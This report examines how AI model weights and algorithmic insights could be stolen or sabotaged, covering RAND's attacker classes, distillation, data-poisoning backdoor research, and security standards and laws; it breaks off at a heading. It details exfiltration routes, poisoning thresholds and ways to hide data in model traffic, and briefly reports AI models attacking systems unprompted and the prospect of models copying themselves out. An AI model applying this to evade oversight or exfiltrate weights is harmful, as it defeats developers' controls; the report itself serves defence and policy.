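*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how an attacker might copy the weights of a frontier model. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and looked for past attacks on ordinary computer systems that used the same methods.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It then uses the experts' judgments to estimate how likely each class would be to succeed with each of 38 routes. The last two columns below are counts of these routes.

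| Class of attacker | Largest operation in the class | Routes with more than a 20% chance | Routes with more than a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | 15 | 2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | 29 | 13 |
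| Leading state hacking groups, in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | 37 | 18 |
| The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | 38 | 29 |

The number of promising routes grows by the largest proportion between the lone professional and the syndicate, partly because a syndicate can bribe or threaten staff. RAND groups insiders with syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, and it scores each route by whichever of the two is better at it. No single attacker in that class has all 13 promising routes. For example, a disgruntled researcher may have excellent access but not know how to find a flaw in an operating system.

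Each percentage is RAND's estimate of the chance that a route would bring a thief a step closer to the weights, not the chance that the thief would steal the model. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about what the top states can do. RAND thinks its estimates for those states may be too low, because most of their operations never become public.

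### Nine categories of attack

RAND groups the 38 routes into nine categories. Most of the examples below come from its study, and none involved the theft of a frontier model.

| Category | Past example | Weakest class with more than a 60% chance by some route |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through computers that lacked an available security update | Professionals |
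| Using someone's login details | Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung | Professionals |
| Undermining the system that controls access | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines and weakened its products | Most capable states |
| Going around the main defences | A Heathrow airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick holding plans for protecting the Queen | State groups |
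| Attacking AI software and models | Attackers slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI | Syndicates and insiders |
| Reaching protected data or networks by unusual means | Over 15 years, 17 families of malicious software used USB devices to reach computers with no internet connection | State groups |
| Getting physical access | Thieves posing as night cleaners tampered with computers at a Japanese bank's London office | Syndicates and insiders |
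| Compromising a supplier | Thieves reached the records of 110 million customers of Target, a US retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning contractor | Syndicates and insiders |
| Recruiting or coercing people | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for more than a decade | Syndicates and insiders |

A real theft would probably combine several of these kinds of attack. For example, a spy might bribe a contractor for a login, use it to reach an internal network and then look for a forgotten copy of the weights. Strong protection against one kind of attack can therefore leave a developer open to another. RAND points out that a recruiter can also lie about who they work for. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claimed to be campaigning for more openness about AI.

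### Why a conversation can leak an algorithmic insight

The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes. Reading a one-terabyte file aloud at ten characters a second would take more than 3,000 years, while explaining the idea that made the model better might take two minutes. An engineer can therefore give away an algorithmic insight in casual conversation, but not a set of weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's method to these insights in July 2026, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They list 44 routes in the same nine categories. Most come from the earlier study, but six are new:

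- recruiting or exploiting former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- corrupting training data so that a model later helps to leak secrets

Some known routes matter more for stealing insights than for stealing weights. A hidden microphone could pick up a password that helps a thief reach the weights, but it might record all the insights a thief wants. The experts considered human spying and careless talk the greatest concern. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An internal AI assistant could also leak information by showing an employee details of a project they don't have permission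 to see.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen insight helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But the insight can improve every model they build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a technique that made language models much easier to use. A rival who had learned it before publication could have improved all its later models.

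Stealing a leading company's methods could greatly reduce the computing power a rival needs to catch up. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better methods. At that rate, a company two years behind in its methods would need about eight times as much computing power as the leader for the same result. However, some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently.

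### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distill a developer's model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model, without ever getting the weights. The copy learns only what those answers reveal, whereas someone who stole the weights could run the whole model immediately and try to remove its safeguards. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, so securing the servers does little to prevent it. But the rival's questions pass through the developer's own systems, so the developer has a chance to notice them.

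In a related method, model extraction, attackers try to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a complete model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously impossible.

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned about distillation by six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies reported that these companies had taken billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through intermediaries to get around bans on Chinese users, and spread their requests across many services to avoid notice. The agencies said distillation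 was the core of the companies' AI development and had greatly reduced their costs and development times.

Some of the dates in the warning conflict. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But they listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House had already made the broader accusation. The error doesn't disprove that accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the warning's details.

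In 2024, RAND estimated that even the most capable states had only about a 50% chance of succeeding with distillation. Both findings can be right, because a company can gain a lot from a model's answers without reproducing the model. RAND also listed distillation among seven routes that could change very quickly.

The agencies advised developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller, and a detector caught 90% of distillers but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 11 honest accounts would get altered answers for every distiller caught. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's earlier plans would worry China's AI companies much.

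### Thefts on record

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved know-how rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI supercomputers while setting up a business in China. Prosecutors alleged in a 2024 indictment that he began uploading files in May 2022 and that Google first detected an upload in December 2023. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

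In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice pointed to his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he promised to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government or known that he would, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

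Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case establishes that an insider took valuable AI secrets, but not that a government sent him.

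*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the previous year and taken details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Weights have also leaked, and in the public cases the developer had first shared them with outsiders. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. RAND counts these as at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model among the most capable of its time. They are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding of no confirmed weight theft, since the people who first received the files had permission to have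 them.

### Corrupting a model in training

Both RAND studies are about theft. Sabotage may be easier, because corrupting a model does not require getting terabytes of data out of a building.

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text designed to teach a model a hidden behaviour, a method known as data poisoning. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

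In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). To the training data, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and some models trained on more or less data than usual.

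One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times the smallest model's 12 billion. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed the same percentage as for the smallest model, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents.

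The result weakens the idea that size protects a model, but the experiment was limited. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simple, harmless behaviour. The experiment did not show whether the same number of documents could teach a model to write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. If a filter removed 90% of them, the attacker would need to plant about 2,500 for 250 to survive. Filtering therefore makes the attack harder, but only modestly so for a state that can run thousands of websites.

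An insider can interfere with training more directly. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It said that the intern had not affected its commercial models and that online reports had exaggerated the damage. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

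Subtle interference would be harder to notice, because AI experiments often fail for innocent reasons. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments and 20 normally fail. A saboteur who spoils four of the other 80 raises the expected number of failures to 24. Chance alone often changes the total by that much, so the team would have little reason to suspect sabotage. It might abandon a good idea that appeared not to work.

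A saboteur who compromises one supplier can reach many companies at once. In 2022, attackers altered the test version of PyTorch, software for training AI models, and stole data. Someone with the same access could instead have changed how the software trained models. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings. According to press reports that RAND cites, the operation attacked five suppliers and used front companies to get one mechanic into the plant. AI developers depend on outside companies for chips, cooling, cloud services and software, and an attacker could get in through any of them.

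### Attacks on data centres

Attackers could destroy a data centre's equipment without defeating its digital security. They may not even have to enter the building, because the equipment needs constant electricity and cooling, which they could interrupt from outside. But if the developer has copies of the model's weights elsewhere, it would lose time and computing power in an attack on one site but still have the model.

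Known attacks on data centres range from robbery to war. RAND describes how robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years. In 2021, a Texas man pleaded guilty to planning to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia, after trying to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee. During Myanmar's military coup the same year, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

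In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Although these were general cloud sites, the strikes show that a large technology company can lose several data centres in a war. A company's guards can do very little to stop a military drone.

### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

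*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would probably sabotage a rival's advanced AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They reason that a country with AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it from developing such AI.

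"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments could fairly easily stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI, because AI data centres are large, visible and vulnerable. They could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies openly and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that if every government expected this response, none would risk racing for such a lead. It calls the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To reduce the danger of a wider war, it recommends that governments agree on what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities.

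Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government can see a missile launch and can promise to retaliate afterwards. With AI, it would have to act before the rival succeeded, using uncertain intelligence about a project inside a company. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the point when AI starts rapidly improving itself would be a poor trigger because it is hard to define and observe, and another government might notice it too late to respond. Researchers at RAND also warned that a government afraid of falling behind might attack too early and so start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

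Supporters reply that a government might hold back even if sabotage were only likely, not certain, and that AI companies employ so many people that a rival's spies would probably learn something. This is a reasonable answer while projects need huge data centres, but they may not need them for long. If better methods keep halving the computing power required every eight months, a project that needs eight large data centres today could fit into one in two years. Engineers would also keep their knowledge if a data centre were bombed.

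The argument also conflicts with the usual aim of AI security. If a developer kept out every foreign spy and saboteur, other governments would know less about its progress and have only violent ways of stopping it. But weak security is also dangerous, because a spy with enough access to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it, and criminals may be able to steal it too. The paper favours keeping weights from terrorists and other criminals while leaving states able to threaten each other's projects. This would be hard for a developer to do, since criminals and states often use the same flaws.

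### Weaker attackers with AI tools

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that skill is scarce and expensive. AI systems that can find software flaws or write convincing messages provide some of that skill cheaply. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work.

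The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence to check its claims. But AI has become more capable since then, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without a person directing them.

RAND estimates that a lone professional has a 20–40% chance of succeeding with a previously unknown software flaw, while a syndicate has a 60–80% chance. As a rough illustration, if AI raised an attacker's chance from 30% to 70% at each of three independent steps in a theft, the chance of completing all three would rise from about 3% to 34%. More people may also try. If ten attackers made independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89%.

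AI helps less with steps that depend on people or physical access. If one of the three steps requires an employee to accept a bribe, and only one in ten would, the attack can succeed at most 10% of the time, however good the software is. AI can write the first message to that employee, but someone may still have to build trust, hand over money or enter a building.

Developers can use the same tools to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does. They then have to fix every affected system, because an attacker needs only one they missed. RAND estimated that unpatched software was already among the best routes for the weakest attackers, giving even amateurs a 40–60% chance of success. If an AI system can work out from a new update which flaw it repairs, companies have less time to install the update before attackers use the flaw.

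## How well are AI developers protected today?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals away from their model weights, but not a determined government, according to outside assessments that became public in December 2026. Anthropic has conceded much of this. The assessments use a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024 with its study of how attackers could steal weights.

### The five security levels

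RAND defines each level by the class of attacker a system should stop, then lists the measures it considers the minimum for doing so. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, regular software updates, a commercial cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, hardware keys for logging in, security tests by an outside firm |
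| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies of the weights, no direct reading of them even by approved staff, approval of sensitive actions by several people, mock attacks by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most routine operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, chips that protect the weights while in use, a ban on personal devices near the weights |
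| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network except for models that serve customers, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

Each level is defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop, but the measures listed for it are specific steps to take, so a company could take every step and still fail to stop those attackers. SL3 requires two independent layers of protection, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% at SL3, about 6% at SL4 and about 0.4% at SL5. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's login opened all eight, they would protect no better than a single layer.

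The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights would be impossible to secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

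### The December 2026 assessments

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter put the companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member who has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' cybersecurity spending did not match the dangers they describe and that the government should require them to do more. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

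Other accounts differ slightly about the rating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also gives it as "at or just below" level three (SL3), while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below that level. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level meant to stop a malicious employee.

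Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This objection is reasonable, because an outsider judging an AI company cannot see how many people have access to the weights or whether anyone responds to the alarms. NRC inspectors, by comparison, used to spend a week inside a nuclear plant before a mock attack. But missing information could make a rating too generous as well as too harsh.

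The objection also does not undermine the main finding, because Anthropic had already said something similar. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It classed sophisticated insiders, and states that use new combinations of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to become able to. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic fully meets SL3.

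The same report described a smaller failure. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the access had been open for several weeks by then. The contractors took no model weights or customer data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company had also overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological misuse filters for eleven months.

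In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, Rao writes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). RAND includes such programmes among its SL2 measures, so the break-in is partly a sign of a safeguard working. Access to one of a company's systems also doesn't necessarily give access to its model weights. Still, a state could put far more people on the same task.

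### What the companies promise

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it began applying a security standard called ASL-3, with more than 100 measures, including early limits on outgoing data. Shortly before, it had narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, including employees who have or can request access to systems that process the model weights. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, despite the similar names.

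In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained this standard. It dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and began publishing regular risk reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), starts its review of specific risks with sabotage by the company's own models. These reports give outsiders more to check than a promise does, as the August admission shows. But admitting a weakness doesn't oblige the company to stop work until the weakness is fixed.

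OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that reach "High" capability in a dangerous field. For models that reach "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development as well as at release. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. Delaying a release keeps customers from misusing a model but does not protect the company's own copy from theft.

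Google DeepMind's framework is easier to compare with RAND's scale because it names security levels. However, the company presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, and argues that one company's security achieves little if its rivals don't match it. xAI's 2025 framework set a lower target of stopping a motivated attacker who does not work for a state.

Policies tied to a model's release also fail to cover unreleased models, which need protection too. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains models it does not intend to release. A thief would have good reason to steal one of these models rather than a released one.

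### What the draft SL5 standard would require

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a detailed attempt to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements. Members of the SL5 Task Force wrote it. The task force is a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it. The version on the group's site, updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls.

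The draft is voluntary and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company could cut a model off from the internet and still get much of the model's value by using it internally.

**Buildings.** All computers with access to protected information would have to be in "Red Zones", which follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio signals, and normally no windows. Staff enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow them in, and may not bring in wireless devices. Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. As with the 15-minute rule for Tier 1 pathogens, these limits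 help only if an intruder needs longer than that to complete the theft or sabotage.

**Networks.** The weights would stay in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated area inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there, so researchers could not write and try out code inside it. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility. Links between facilities would need two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

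**Hardware.** To protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them, AI chips would have to encrypt data passing between chips, resist tampering and block unauthorised code. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. For example, some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacturing, so developers need to ask for them years in advance.

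**Staff.** The company would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. It would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, using a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Staff at the higher levels would have to report foreign contacts and travel. Only those at the top level could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people would always have to be present.

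The draft acknowledges its weak points. A private company cannot search government intelligence files, so its vetting may never be good enough to catch a spy whom a foreign service has prepared for years. The draft requires developers to isolate and screen all incoming data, but acknowledges that no current method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. This gap is serious because 250 documents were enough to poison the models in Anthropic's experiment. The draft also has no measures specifically for AI systems that turn against their developer, though many of the defences against spies would help. It calls for tests of whether data can be smuggled out, but lets each developer decide how often to run them.

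### Limiting outgoing data

The draft's most distinctive measure is a physical limit on how much data can leave a Weight Enclave. It depends on weights being much larger than anything researchers normally need to take out. Even a clever attack cannot send more data through a connection than the connection can carry.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could send them out in about 44 hours over a modest office connection of 100 megabits a second. If hardware limited outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, the same transfer would take about five and a half years.

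A thief would not need a perfect copy. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight takes up only four bits, so a thief could shrink a model that uses 16 bits per weight to a quarter of its size before stealing it. Many models also divide their work among separate parts, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
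|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2,000 gigabytes | 44 hours | 2,000 days |
| A compressed copy | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 500 days |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 125 gigabytes | 3 hours | 125 days |

RAND therefore recommends setting the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Developers also need to add up everyone's allowance. In one of RAND's examples, 50 researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take out the smallest file in the table in two and a half months.

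The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. A limit that delays the theft by 125 days is enough for a developer that discovers intruders within a month, but not for one that takes half a year.

The limit is much harder to apply to a public chatbot. If an answer is about 3 kilobytes, 1 gigabyte covers about 330,000 answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day sends out 3 terabytes, more than the model's 2 terabytes. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would have the whole model in 67 days. RAND's experts argued more heatedly about such limits than about most measures. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others considered them useless and very disruptive.

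Two papers suggest ways to reduce the problem. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights, so a developer could compress its answers and set a lower limit on outgoing data. The most capable model could also give very short replies to a weaker one, which would write the full answer outside the protected area. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing answers for hidden data. In its example, a theft that would have taken two days would take more than a year. The check only detects smuggling, but a developer could hold back each answer until it passed.

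Even a perfectly enforced limit would leave several other routes open:

- Algorithmic insights are tiny. At 1 gigabyte a day, 50 megabytes of code would leave in 72 minutes, and a conversation doesn't pass through the connection at all.
- A drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket. The SL5 draft would have staff move large files between sites on encrypted drives, which makes the drives and the people who carry them targets.
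- A saboteur needs to get data in, not out.
- A rival can still learn from whatever answers the developer sells.

The method would also fail if developers learned to fit dangerous capabilities into much smaller models.

### The federal draft on AI data centres

In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines. It divides a data centre into areas for computing, storage, access and management, and describes the threats to them.

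Some of the draft's most useful passages are about sabotage. In the largest AI data centres, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and faulty chips can produce wrong answers without any warning, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. The draft also warns that an attacker can alter the software built into individual components in ways that survive wiping a computer and replacing its drives. Its advice includes logging users' queries to detect distillation, requiring a person to approve critical actions, and checking every user and device continuously.

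The draft does not cover the site's perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain or staff, which NIST plans to deal with separately. These gaps matter because the draft itself lists insiders and compromised suppliers among the threats, and an attacker can stop a data centre by cutting off its cooling without touching a computer. A company that followed all the draft's advice could still be vulnerable to a bribed technician.

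The draft also does not state which attackers a data centre should withstand. Its recommendations are basic, and private companies may ignore them. Comments closed on September 25. Older standards are a poor substitute because they rely on assumptions that can fail in AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* discusses these assumptions, which concern how computer systems are laid out and monitored.

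### Why the gap persists

Strict security slows research, and AI companies compete on speed. Researchers like to test an idea, look inside the model and try again immediately. Many of the programs they use for this give them full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's rules at SL3 and above. If a team tests an idea every two days, and a security review adds a day to each test, the team will test a third fewer ideas in a year.

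Frontier developers also have to run their models in many places for many customers. If a company keeps copies of its weights at 20 sites, and each site has an independent 1% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%. Keeping the weights at one site would be safer, but customers would get slower service, and a single site may not have enough electricity for the largest training runs. The SL5 draft's ban on direct network links between enclaves might make training across several sites impossible.

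Money is another obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* argues that each additional layer of security costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Some of what SL5 requires cannot be bought, since only a government can grant security clearances or share secret intelligence about attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, staff checks and buildings, so that the United States could adopt SL5 if necessary. The SL5 team has started building mock data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

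These obstacles explain why companies lack SL5 better than they explain any shortfall at SL3. A company doesn't need to wait for new chips to reduce the number of people with access, remove spare copies of its weights or hire outsiders to test its defenses by attacking them. Neuberger's criticism that the companies could already do much more is therefore strongest at SL3, where they lack protection against criminals and their own employees.

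## What does the law require of AI developers, and what could it require?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to address security. None of these laws describes the attackers a company must be able to stop, as a design basis threat does for nuclear reactors, and none requires a particular level on RAND's scale. The EU law leaves most of the decision about how much protection is needed to the company, while the two state laws mainly require a company to publish a security policy and follow it. US federal law adds few binding requirements.

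| | Who is covered | Attackers named | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | None in the Act; its voluntary code names insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
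| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | "Internal or external parties" | No inspector; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
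| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers who volunteer | None | Federal agencies, which test the model and not its protection | None |

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. An explanatory passage, published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, mentions leaks, cyberattacks and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data.

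A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains what "adequate" might mean. A company can follow the code or show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Each company therefore writes its own design basis threat, so two companies with equally dangerous models could prepare for different attackers, as two laboratories with the same virus can.

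The code then requires a company to keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit how many people can access them, and run background checks on those people. The company must also look for signs of tampering in its training data, isolate models that might copy themselves out of its systems, and arrange regular outside reviews and mock attacks where the risk warrants them. It may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective.

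The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. But it means that the duty to protect a model ends when someone else releases the weights of a more capable one. If open models trailed the leaders by six months, a company would have to guard each leading model for only about six months. The exemption also covers protection against sabotage, even though a saboteur who corrupts an exempt model can still harm everyone who uses it.

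Companies must send the AI Office a report that describes their security goal, their measures and how these compare with guidance such as RAND's study of model weights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information, access to models or recalls. The experts who led the drafting of the security chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Without enough specialists, the office could check whether a report was complete but not whether the defences would work.

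### California and New York

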